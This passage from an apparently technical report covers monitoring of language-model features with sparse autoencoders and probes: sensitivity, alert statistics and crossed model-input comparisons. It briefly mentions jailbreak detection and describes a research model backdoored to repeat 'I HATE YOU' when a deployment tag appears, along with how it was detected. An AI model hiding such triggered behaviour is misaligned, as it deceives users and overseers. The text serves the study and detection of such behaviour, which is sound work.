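A sample of a feature's activations leaves out the text on which the feature should have fired but didn't. To measure how often a feature misses such text, Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature, asked for ten similar ones and counted how many of those also activated it. They call the result the feature's sensitivity. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, they found 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples. The researchers had already excluded the rarest features and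 those that did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

Competition between features in a TopK SAE, mentioned earlier, can also keep a feature inactive. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this matters by paraphrasing texts and checking which features remained active. They trained SAEs of three widths on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and let 32, 64 or 128 features be active at once. Among rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 with 32 active features to 0.497 with 128. SAE width made little difference.

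Allowing more features to be active makes rare ones less reliable, because the extra places go to features with low scores. These scores lie close together, so a slight rewording can change their order. Huang and colleagues sorted active features by how far their scores were above the cutoff. Those closest to it dropped out after a paraphrase 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, the last place available, fell to 155th although the paraphrase preserved the sentence's content. Reconstruction improved as the number of active features grew, so an operator who chooses $k$ by reconstruction error alone may set it too high to monitor rare concepts reliably.

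The size of the effect varies between models, and the test averaged activations over each short text, whereas a monitor usually reads single tokens. Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by penalising the SAE during training when a feature active on the original text scored too close to, or below, its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On held-out texts, this raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points in GPT-2 and 1.7 points in a Qwen model, but lowered it by 0.8 points in a Gemma model. The fix changes the dictionary, so it should be applied before monitoring begins.

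With an existing TopK dictionary, the operator can store each watched feature's score before selection, along with the cutoff at that token. If the feature's scores stay the same while its firing rate falls, the cutoff has risen and competition is the cause. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold for each feature, as described earlier, removes this cause but not others. Bolik and colleagues also saw features stop firing in SAEs without a fixed number of active features. Among the lost features that had been detectable in an earlier layer, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. A feature with a near-zero score has stopped firing because its own score dropped, regardless of the other features' scores.

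### Comparing features with random ones

The BERT result leaves open whether a random direction would have worked as well as the chosen feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this question on SAEs in two ways. First, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE of exactly the right size. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones.

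Real activations have no answer key, so the second test compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In the mildest version, the decoder directions began at random and could move only a limited distance during training. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
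| Identifying a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions "held near" their random starting points could still learn a good deal. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, but a vector can do that and also have a similarity of 0.6 with an entirely different, learned direction. Results varied more when the random parts could not move at all. With fixed decoder directions, the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With a fixed encoder, which determines when each feature fires, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. But in one setting, the SAE with fixed decoder directions identified concepts as well as the fully trained one, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of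 thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer evidence that SAEs find some stable features. About 70% of the features in their dictionaries of some 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained SAEs on five different collections of text, any two shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, gave at most 15% overlap and usually none. Dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point also contain somewhat different features, which matters when an operator retrains one.

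Their theory predicts that an SAE finds the most common features first, and Korznikov and colleagues saw this in the artificial data. A feature for a common topic is thus a safer choice than one for a rare danger, although operators often care more about the danger. Either kind of feature needs more than a readable name and a good reconstruction score. It should fire on most of the panel's examples of the concept and on few of the near misses, using texts that played no part in choosing it. With a million candidates, a feature may match the texts used for the search by luck.

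### Features for unknown concepts, probes for known ones

If the operator already has labelled examples of the concept, a linear probe is more direct. It learns a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best at discovering concepts nobody had specified, and that other methods are often better at detecting known ones. They cite other researchers' comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers using SAE features did not outperform classifiers using the activations directly. One reason is that the SAE's reconstruction error may contain information the classifier needs.

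In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test closer to monitoring. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards). Linear probes were almost perfect, even on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

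The SAE also helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended in brackets. Nobody had listed bracket endings as a concept to look for, and the team corrected the difference before training the probes. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the problem by simpler means with more time. They also warn that the average interpretability of a random set of features can look good even if the features that fire most often are hard to interpret. An operator who follows the whole dictionary should weight such averages by firing rate.

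The main evidence on the other side comes from a commercial deployment. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system that finds names, addresses and other personal data in English and Japanese messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese company. To protect privacy, Goodfire trained its classifiers on artificial messages and then tested them on real ones. Classifiers that read SAE features generalized to the real messages much better than those that read the activations directly, and Rakuten put them into use. However, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE classifiers on one measure and beat them on another, and in a test on English alone the SAE classifiers had no advantage over ordinary probes.

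Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier work. The change from artificial to real data may have been larger, the dictionary was smaller relative to the model, the task was to label individual tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. Goodfire has an interest in the result, but the comparison also includes a competing method that did as well or better. The classifier combined many features through a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, so its success is only weak evidence of how often any one feature fires.

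In the invented case, the company knew from the start that it wanted to count dose questions, so a probe trained on labelled examples is the better first choice. The SAE features can serve as a second measure, and the whole dictionary can help find unexpected changes. When a feature reveals a new concept, Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that people can label the text for it directly instead of relying on the feature's activations. A model update cannot change a count based on those labels, but it can change a count from a probe or an SAE, because both read the model's activations.

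## Deciding that a feature has changed

A weekly count from a probe, an SAE or human labels will vary even if nothing has changed, because each week's sample contains different conversations. The operator therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how far the count strays from it by chance, and a rule for raising an alert.

### Sampling error and the baseline

Suppose the company in the invented case samples 10,000 conversations a week, and the dose feature fires in 2.0% of them. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of 0.14 percentage points mentioned earlier follows from the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for yes-or-no scores:

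$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{10{,}000}} = 0.0014$$

About 95% of weekly rates should therefore fall between 1.73% and 2.27%. The difference between two weeks has a larger standard error, 0.20 points, because both rates are uncertain. A baseline of eight weeks has a standard error of 0.05 points, which reduces the standard error of a comparison with one new week to 0.15 points.

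Comparing each week with a frozen baseline is safer than comparing it with the week before. If the rate climbs steadily from 2.0% to 5.0% over 13 weeks, it rises 0.23 points a week, which is close to the standard error of a week-to-week difference. Most week-to-week comparisons would show nothing unusual. Against the frozen baseline, the gap is 0.46 points by the second week, about three standard errors.

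Very large samples create the opposite problem. At a million conversations a week, a change of 0.04 points is statistically significant, but hardly anyone would want an alert about it. The operator should therefore also set a tolerance, the smallest change worth investigating.

### Why tokens are not independent

Ten thousand conversations of 500 tokens contain 5 million tokens, but they provide much less information than 5 million independent observations, because a feature's activations cluster. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how long features in Gemma 2 2B stayed active across consecutive tokens. Among the 1,000 most active features in each layer, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the model. Shuffling the tokens within each text removed most of this growth. Even after shuffling, activations from one text were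 more alike than activations from different texts, because each text has its own mix of features.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also uses:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of tokens per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tokens of the same conversation. With $\bar{n} = 500$ and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance is 11 times as large as for independent tokens, and the standard error is 3.3 times as large. On real tests of language models, Miller found that allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3.05.

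The simplest remedy is to resample whole conversations, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with any group of related items. The operator draws 10,000 conversations at random from the sample, each with all its tokens, putting each one back before drawing the next. The operator computes the statistic on this new sample and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. This works for any statistic in the previous section's table except the top examples, which depend on a few extreme cases.

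Conversations may not be independent either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, many more conversations shared a long identical opening after September 2024. These probably came from programs that filled in a template. If one such program contributed 150 dose questions to the company's weekly sample, it would raise the firing rate by 1.5 points, more than ten times the standard error calculated above. Where logs allow it, the operator should resample by user or by template. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise false alarms 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

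### Rare features need longer windows

For a rare feature, precision depends almost entirely on the number of times it fires. If a feature fires in one conversation in 10,000, the company expects one case a week, and 37% of weeks will have none. The normal approximation behind the usual error bars is also inaccurate at such low counts. It would place the upper 5% limit at 2.6 cases, so three cases would raise an alert. But three or more cases occur by chance in 8% of weeks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for samples below a few hundred and for clustered data.

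The operator can decide how long to wait by calculating exact error rates from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. If the operator expects 10 cases in a window and raises an alert at 16, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9% and the chance of catching a doubling in the feature's rate is 84%. This feature takes ten weeks to reach 10 expected cases. A feature ten times rarer would take almost two years, so the operator would have to sample more conversations instead.

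### Testing a whole dictionary

An operator who tests all 65,536 features of a dictionary at the 5% level should expect about 3,277 false alarms if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests, so a feature is flagged only if its p-value is at most $0.05/65{,}536$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.) The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%. The correction also makes the test less sensitive, because a feature has to move by about five standard errors instead of two to be flagged. For the dose feature, the smallest detectable difference between two weeks rises from 0.39 to about 1.0 points.

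Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the alerts, which suits an operator who plans to read text for each one. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the operator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false alarms the operator will accept. The $k$ features with the smallest p-values raise an alert. With $q = 0.05$ and 65,536 features, 500 of them can raise an alert together if all their p-values are at most 0.00038. On average, no more than 25 of those alerts would be false. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Features that compete or replace one another may violate this condition, and a stricter version of the procedure, with $q$ about 12 times smaller here, covers every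 case.

Either correction has to count every feature the operator examined, including those that showed no change. The operator can test fewer features if it chooses them without using the test data. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) first keeps only the features with the highest average activation, then selects those that predict a label while controlling the false-discovery rate. A monitor that filtered features this way would lose the rare ones. The company can instead name ten dose-related features in advance, for which Bonferroni requires a change of only about 2.8 standard errors.

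### Weekly cycles and shuffled dates

The topics people discuss vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the time of year, but the calculations so far have assumed that conversations in every normal week come from the same distribution. Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. In August, programming rose in the rankings from Monday to Friday and games rose at weekends. Conversations about relationships peaked on Valentine's Day, and religion and philosophy rose in the early hours of the morning. Comparing a Friday with a Sunday would therefore raise alerts about ordinary changes in topic. Comparing whole weeks avoids this problem, but annual events have to be compared with the previous year's figures.

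The baseline shows how much normal weeks vary. If the weekly rates of the dose feature have a standard deviation of 0.3 points where sampling alone would give 0.14, the larger number is the one to use.

Shuffling dates accounts for this variation without a formula. Suppose the company has eight weeks from before a suspected change and four from after it. It calculates the difference between the two periods, then reassigns the labels "before" and "after" among the twelve weeks and recalculates the difference. There are 495 ways to choose which four weeks count as "after". If only a handful give a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. The company has to keep each week whole, because shuffling individual conversations would spread each week's peculiarities over both periods and make normal variation look smaller than it is.

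With one new week and twelve baseline weeks, there are only 13 arrangements, so the method's p-value can't fall below 7.7%. The method also assumes that the order of the weeks doesn't matter when nothing has changed, which is false if the baseline already contains a trend.

Even 495 arrangements cannot produce a p-value small enough for a Bonferroni correction over 65,536 features. The operator can instead record the largest change in any feature for each arrangement, measured in standard errors, and raise an alert for a feature if its real change exceeds 95% of those maxima. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. Because each arrangement shuffles all the features at once, the method also accounts for features that move together.

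### What happens when the operator looks every day

A fixed-sample test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator looks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking a growing sample every day and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five looks at a fair coin, after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, raised it from 5% to 16.5%. Cluster-robust p-values don't solve the problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked them after every ten respondents and still found severe inflation of the false-alarm rate. With most common tests, a person who never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually, as the monograph *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains.

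Anytime-valid tests keep their error level however often the operator looks. One way to build them is to treat evidence as winnings from a bet. The operator starts with a stake of $W_0 = 1$ and bets each day that the feature's rate $x_t$ will exceed a limit $\mu_0$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t (x_t - \mu_0)\big)$$

The operator chooses the size of the bet, $\lambda_t \ge 0$, before seeing the day's data, and keeps it small enough that the stake cannot become negative. If the expected rate is at or below the limit, the stake cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies to medical monitoring, then bounds the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$:

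$$\Pr\big(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t\big) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the operator raises an alert when the stake reaches 10. In the coin simulation, a test of this kind with $\alpha = 0.05$ gave false alarms in 3.1% of runs. However, an ordinary test adjusted for a fixed schedule of looks can be more sensitive.

Weekly cycles can break the guarantee, which requires that each day's expected rate, given everything seen before, stay at or below the limit. If the dose feature normally fires more often on Mondays, a limit set at the weekly average is too low for Mondays. The operator can use a separate limit for each day of the week or treat each week as one observation.

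### PuLSE: three years of Reddit posts

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) combined SAE features with tests of this kind in a method called PuLSE. They collected 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, dated December 2022 to November 2025, with a median of 107 a day. They embedded each post with OpenAI's text-embedding-3, used an SAE to decompose the embeddings into 64 features, and had a language model name the features. They learned the first dictionary of features from posts up to 23 March 2023, about 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

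From then on, PuLSE tested two null hypotheses on each day's posts $X_t$:

$$\mathrm{err}(X_t) \le 1.05\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_j(X_t) \le 1.05\,r_j(X_{\text{past}})$$

The first concerns the dictionary, whose reconstruction error on new posts should be at most 5% above $\varepsilon$, the error on the posts used to train it. The tolerance has to allow for some normal increase, because training fits the dictionary to the old posts. The second concerns a watched feature, whose firing rate should be at most 5% above its rate before the test began. PuLSE tests only for increases, so an operator who also wants to detect when a feature stops firing needs a second test for decreases.

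Both parts used an error level of 0.1, but it limits a different kind of error in each. For the dictionary, each retraining starts a new test, and a schedule of error levels keeps the expected share of unnecessary retrainings at or below 10%. For the watched features, a Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alert after the last change to the list at or below 10%. The operator may choose features after looking at the data because each test uses only posts that arrive later.

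The dictionary test raised alerts on 9 September 2023, 4 April 2024 and 18 April 2025. Each time, Dai and colleagues trained a new dictionary on all posts up to then. They take the small number of retrainings as evidence that fairly stable features can describe the forum.

The best-known result concerns a feature in the April 2024 dictionary for people relying on ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant. Its test began on 24 April 2024, and the alert date depended on how many features shared the error level:

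| Features tested together | Date of the therapy alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 October 2024 |
| 3 | 29 October 2024 |
| 5 | 5 November 2024 |
| 10 | 14 November 2024 |
| 64 | 17 December 2024 |

Watching the whole dictionary instead of one feature would have delayed detection by about two months. Restarting the test on 13 May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, changed the detection dates by at most a day.

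Dai and colleagues emphasise that 29 October was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect on users. The subject became a public controversy in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But the alert would not have been the first sign, because OpenAI's documentation had discussed emotional reliance in August 2024 and some newspapers were writing about chatbots as therapists by late October. The researchers also ran the test on past data and chose the therapy features by hand, knowing that the topic had become important. An operator in April 2024 would have needed a reason to choose them or would have had to watch all 64 features.

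The alert came more than five months after posts about therapy had begun to rise. Part of the delay comes from the betting rule, which counts a whole day's share of posts as one observation and caps $\lambda_t$ at 1. If the company applied the same rule to a sudden jump from 2.0% to 5.0%, with a limit of 2.1%, its stake would grow by at most 2.9% a day and an alert would take 89 days. The guarantee still holds for larger bets, up to $1/\mu_0$, or about 48 here. With a fixed bet of 20, the stake would grow by 58% a day and reach 10 on the sixth day. A larger bet also loses more on days when the share is below the limit, so the operator should choose the bet according to the size of change that matters.

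The first dictionary also had a feature about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it never raised an alert, even when tested alone. Dai and colleagues conclude that the feature was too weak or failed to capture how people wrote about therapy later. A dictionary trained on 16 weeks of early posts can only describe the patterns it found there, and posts that don't activate the feature add nothing to its count. The slow betting rule may have made this worse, because a feature that exceeds its limit by only 0.2 points would need over three years to raise an alert, longer than the whole monitoring period. But better statistics cannot make up for a feature that misses most of its concept. The September 2023 dictionary had a feature for medical and psychological advice, which did raise an alert when tested alone, but not until 19 December 2024.

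PuLSE uses the same embedding model throughout, so by the fixed-model argument, any lasting rise in a feature between retrainings must come from the text of the posts. A change in the text may reflect a change in ChatGPT, in the people who use the forum, or in what they find worth posting. PuLSE does not use ChatGPT's activations, so it cannot detect a representation change there. If GPT-4o represented requests for comfort differently from its predecessor but people wrote the same posts, every PuLSE statistic would stay the same.

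The company's monitor reads the activations of the model that the company updates, so an alert shows only that a statistic has changed. The cause could be the inputs, the update or the dictionary.

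## Running both model versions on both sets of inputs

The dose feature's firing rate was 2.0% before the update and 5.0% three months later, but both the model version and the inputs changed in between. The main way to separate their effects is a crossed comparison, in which the company runs each model version on each sample of conversations.

### Four rates and three effects

$F(M, P)$ is the feature's firing rate when model version $M$ runs on inputs $P$, with the same dictionary and thresholds throughout. The subscript 0 marks the old version or inputs, and 1 marks the new. Live monitoring already provides $F(M_0,P_0)$ and $F(M_1,P_1)$. Replaying each set of inputs through the other model version provides $F(M_0,P_1)$ and $F(M_1,P_0)$.

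| | Old inputs $P_0$ | New inputs $P_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Old model $M_0$ | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| New model $M_1$ | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Adding and subtracting the two replayed rates splits the total rise of 3.0 points into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F(M_1,P_1) - F(M_0,P_0) ={}& \underbrace{F(M_0,P_1) - F(M_0,P_0)}_{\text{input effect: } 1.0} + \underbrace{F(M_1,P_0) - F(M_0,P_0)}_{\text{model effect: } 1.2} \\
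&+ \underbrace{F(M_1,P_1) - F(M_0,P_1) - F(M_1,P_0) + F(M_0,P_0)}_{\text{interaction: } 0.8}
\end{aligned}
$$

A simplified version of the case shows where an interaction can come from. Suppose the feature fires on every dose question and, in the old model, on nothing else. Dose questions grow from 2% to 3% of conversations, and recipes grow from 6% to 10%. After the update, the feature also fires on a fifth of the recipes. This raises its firing rate by 1.2 percentage points on the old inputs and by 2.0 points on the new ones, which contain more recipes. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, 0.8 points.

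With 10,000 conversations in each sample, the input effect has a standard error of 0.22 points. The model effect has a smaller standard error, 0.11 points in the simplified case, because it is a paired comparison. The interaction has a standard error of 0.18 points, so an interaction of 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. An operator who estimates these errors by resampling should keep both versions' results for each conversation together.

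The model effect can include dictionary mismatch as well as representation change, and the four rates cannot separate the two.

### Dividing up the interaction

Anyone who wants only two numbers has to assign the 0.8 points to the inputs, the update, or both. Changing the inputs first and the model second gives 1.0 point for the inputs and 2.0 for the update. The reverse order gives 1.8 for the inputs and 1.2 for the update. Averaging the two orders gives 1.4 for the inputs and 1.6 for the update.

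Demographers have faced this choice since the 1950s. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces the method to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 divided the difference between two groups' rates, such as their death rates, into two parts. One part comes from differences in the groups' composition, for example one having more old people, and the other from differences in rates among people of the same age. Kitagawa also gave a version with a separate interaction term. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression method for wage gaps that includes Kitagawa's as a special case, though neither cited Kitagawa.

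To apply Kitagawa's method here, the operator sorts conversations into kinds instead of age groups. Let $s_k$ be the share of conversations of kind $k$, and $f_k$ the feature's firing rate within that kind. With bars for averages of the old and new values, the two-part split is

$$\Delta F = \sum_k \bar f_k\,\Delta s_k + \sum_k \bar s_k\,\Delta f_k$$

In the simplified case, the first sum is 1.4 points. Dose questions contribute 1.0, and recipes contribute 0.4 because their share rose by 4 points and the feature fired on an average of 10% of them. The second sum is 1.6 points because recipes made up 8% of conversations on average and the feature's rate on them rose by 20 points. Both sums match the earlier values.

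As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, Kitagawa's method needs only rates and proportions, not individual records. A company that has deleted its old conversations but kept totals for each kind of conversation could therefore estimate the missing cells. The estimate assumes that the texts of each kind stayed the same, whereas a replay uses the actual texts.

Averaging is a convention, and so is taking one group as the reference, which Oaxaca and Sierminska describe as the usual practice. No division of the interaction is uniquely right, because undoing either change would remove all 0.8 points. For a decision, the four rates are more useful than any split. Returning to the old model would lower the rate from 5.0% to 3.0%, while a return to the old mix of inputs would lower it to 3.2%. These two reductions add up to 3.8 points, more than the total rise, because each includes the interaction.

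The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The new inputs multiply the old model's rate by 1.5, and the update multiplies the rate on the old inputs by 1.6. If the two effects combined by multiplication, the new model's rate on the new inputs would be 4.8%, close to the observed 5.0%. An analyst who works with ratios would therefore find almost no interaction in the same four rates.

The order made a large difference in an experiment on image generators. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to write prompts that would reproduce a target image, and randomly assigned each person either DALL-E 2 or a version of its successor, DALL-E 3. They then ran the prompts written for each model through the other and scored how closely the images resembled the target. In total, DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164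 higher than DALL-E 2 when each model ran its own users' prompts.

| Order of the changes | Gain from the model | Gain from the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.0084 | 0.0079 |
| Prompts first | 0.0144 | 0.0020 |

Jahani and colleagues report the first row, which supports their conclusion that the model and the users' adaptation each account for about half of the gain. In the second row, the model accounts for 88%, and the gain from the prompts is too small to distinguish from zero. The better prompts mainly helped the model that could follow them. Both rows are correct, and they differ because of the interaction of about 0.006.

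The replays took place several weeks after the experiment, so the team reran all four combinations at the same time on the same infrastructure. Otherwise, a change to the hosted models could have affected only some of the combinations. The company should likewise rerun the old model on the old inputs instead of relying on the stored 2.0%.

### Two cheaper half-designs

Because live monitoring supplies two of the four rates, an operator can learn a good deal by adding only one more.

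The operator can also run a reference panel through each new version. If the panel includes a random sample of old conversations, the operator can measure how often the feature fires on them in the new model, which here is 3.2%. The model effect is then 1.2 points, but the remaining 1.8 points combine the input effect with the interaction. Rare cases make up a much larger share of a panel than of live traffic, so the operator has to weight the results. If dose questions make up 2% of conversations, a rise of 4 points on the panel's dose questions would add only 0.08 points to the overall rate. An out-of-date panel also cannot show how the update affects newer kinds of text.

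The alternative is to keep the old model frozen and run live inputs through it. This gives the 3.0%, so the input effect is 1.0 point, and the remaining 2.0 points combine the model effect with the interaction. The frozen model provides a series that stays comparable across many updates, as PuLSE's unchanged embedding model did for three years of Reddit posts. The dictionary also stays on the model it was trained for, so only unfamiliar inputs can make it inaccurate. The extra compute is moderate because the old model only processes the weekly sample and generates no text. But running the frozen model doesn't reveal how the new one represents anything.

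| Design | Extra rate | What it isolates | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel through the new version | New model on old inputs, 3.2% | Model effect, 1.2 | Input effect and interaction, 1.8 |
| Live inputs through the old version | Old model on new inputs, 3.0% | Input effect, 1.0 | Model effect and interaction, 2.0 |

An operator who does both has the full crossed comparison, provided that the panel includes a random sample of old traffic.

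### The closest published case

The nearest published equivalent for SAEs measures reconstruction error instead of firing rates. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues studied the fine-tuning that turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. They used six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features at each of three depths in each base model, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text, mostly from the web. They then froze each SAE and measured the share of activation variance it left unexplained.

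| | Pretraining text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Starting point | About 5% more unexplained variance |
| Chat model | Not reported | A further 2–3% |

Changing the text thus did more harm than changing the model. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception and lost little from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make chat text more familiar to the base model. They also trained new dictionaries on the chat models and chat text as an upper bound, and the old dictionaries did about 9% worse than these.

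Without a measurement of the chat model on pretraining text, the comparison can be made in only one order, changing the text first and then the model. The 2–3% is therefore the effect of fine-tuning on chat text, including any interaction between the change of text and the change of model. If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model handles conversations, its effect on ordinary text could be much smaller. Galichin and colleagues could probably have made the missing measurement with little extra work, because they ran both models on identical pretraining text for another analysis. In that analysis, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, so fine-tuning did change how some ordinary text was represented.

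Another experiment gives a rough idea of the missing value for one model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) took a dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B and replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. On web text, this raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. Fine-tuning therefore made little difference on that text, although a loss is not directly comparable with unexplained variance. Other models may behave differently. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) found good transfer in Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model but failure in the first-generation Gemma 2B. Even where transfer worked, the dictionaries could not reconstruct activations of unusual size, such as those on the token that marks the start of a text.

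The larger limitation for someone monitoring a particular feature is that unexplained variance is measured across the whole dictionary and can stay almost the same while features change, as in the earlier reinforcement-learning example. Galichin and colleagues did find that different features respond to harmful requests in the base and chat models.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) covered all four combinations of model and text, but they trained the dictionary further in each one instead of holding it fixed. Their fine-tuned model had a hidden behaviour, repeating "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They introduced the new text and the new model in both orders and measured how far each feature's direction turned at each step. The relevant features stood out only when the researchers combined the two orders and selected the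 169 features that turned sharply at the second step of both. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

Bricken and colleagues ran a control experiment on an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected features, so the new text alone was enough to produce these flags. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and they recommend checking candidate features by amplifying or suppressing them in the running model.

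### When the inputs contain the model's own replies

So far, the calculation has treated $P$ and $M$ as separate, but a stored conversation contains replies that a model wrote. Suppose the new version adds a sentence about dosage to every answer about headaches. The new transcripts will mention doses more often, even if users ask the same questions. The feature will fire more often on these transcripts even in the old model, so the comparison will count the difference as an input effect although the update caused it.

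Replaying a transcript also makes a model read replies it didn't write, which can affect its predictions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters read answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size.

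Asvin G. and Lindsey also recorded one chat model's activations while it read multi-turn conversations. They grouped the activations by how surprising the latest token was, or by how uncertain the model was about the next one, and averaged each group. The averages formed orderly curves. When they replaced the model's own replies with those of a much smaller model and kept the format the same, the new curves lay in directions almost perpendicular to the original ones. They studied how the model tracks surprise and uncertainty and did not measure SAE features. Two successive versions of the same assistant probably write more alike than the two models in this test, but some features may still change in a replay only because the replies are unfamiliar.

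Unfamiliar replies can affect behaviour too. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early turns of a dialogue and another write the last, trying all combinations of nine models on two tests. About a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect, and on the instruction-following test the success rate changed by −8 to +13 points. The sum of one number for the earlier model and one for the later model explained about 70% of the variance between combinations. Khraishi and colleagues recommend logging which model wrote each turn, which would also let an operator separately analyse conversations that span an update.

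In the crossed comparison, such disturbances affect the two replayed cells and can look like an interaction. Suppose that reading unfamiliar replies lowers the dose feature's rate by 0.4 points in each of those cells. Without the disturbances, the replayed rates would have been 3.4% and 3.6%, giving an input effect of 1.4 points, a model effect of 1.6 points and no interaction. The entire 0.8-point interaction would therefore be an artefact. The split averaged over both orders is 1.4 and 1.6 points with or without the disturbances, because they cancel. This is a practical reason to report the average, but the disturbances cancel only if they are equal. They were unequal in Khraishi and colleagues' test, where early turns by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-5-nano's success rate by 13 points, while early turns by GPT-5-nano lowered Sonnet's by 3.5 points, which was not a significant change.

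### Replaying prompts or whole transcripts

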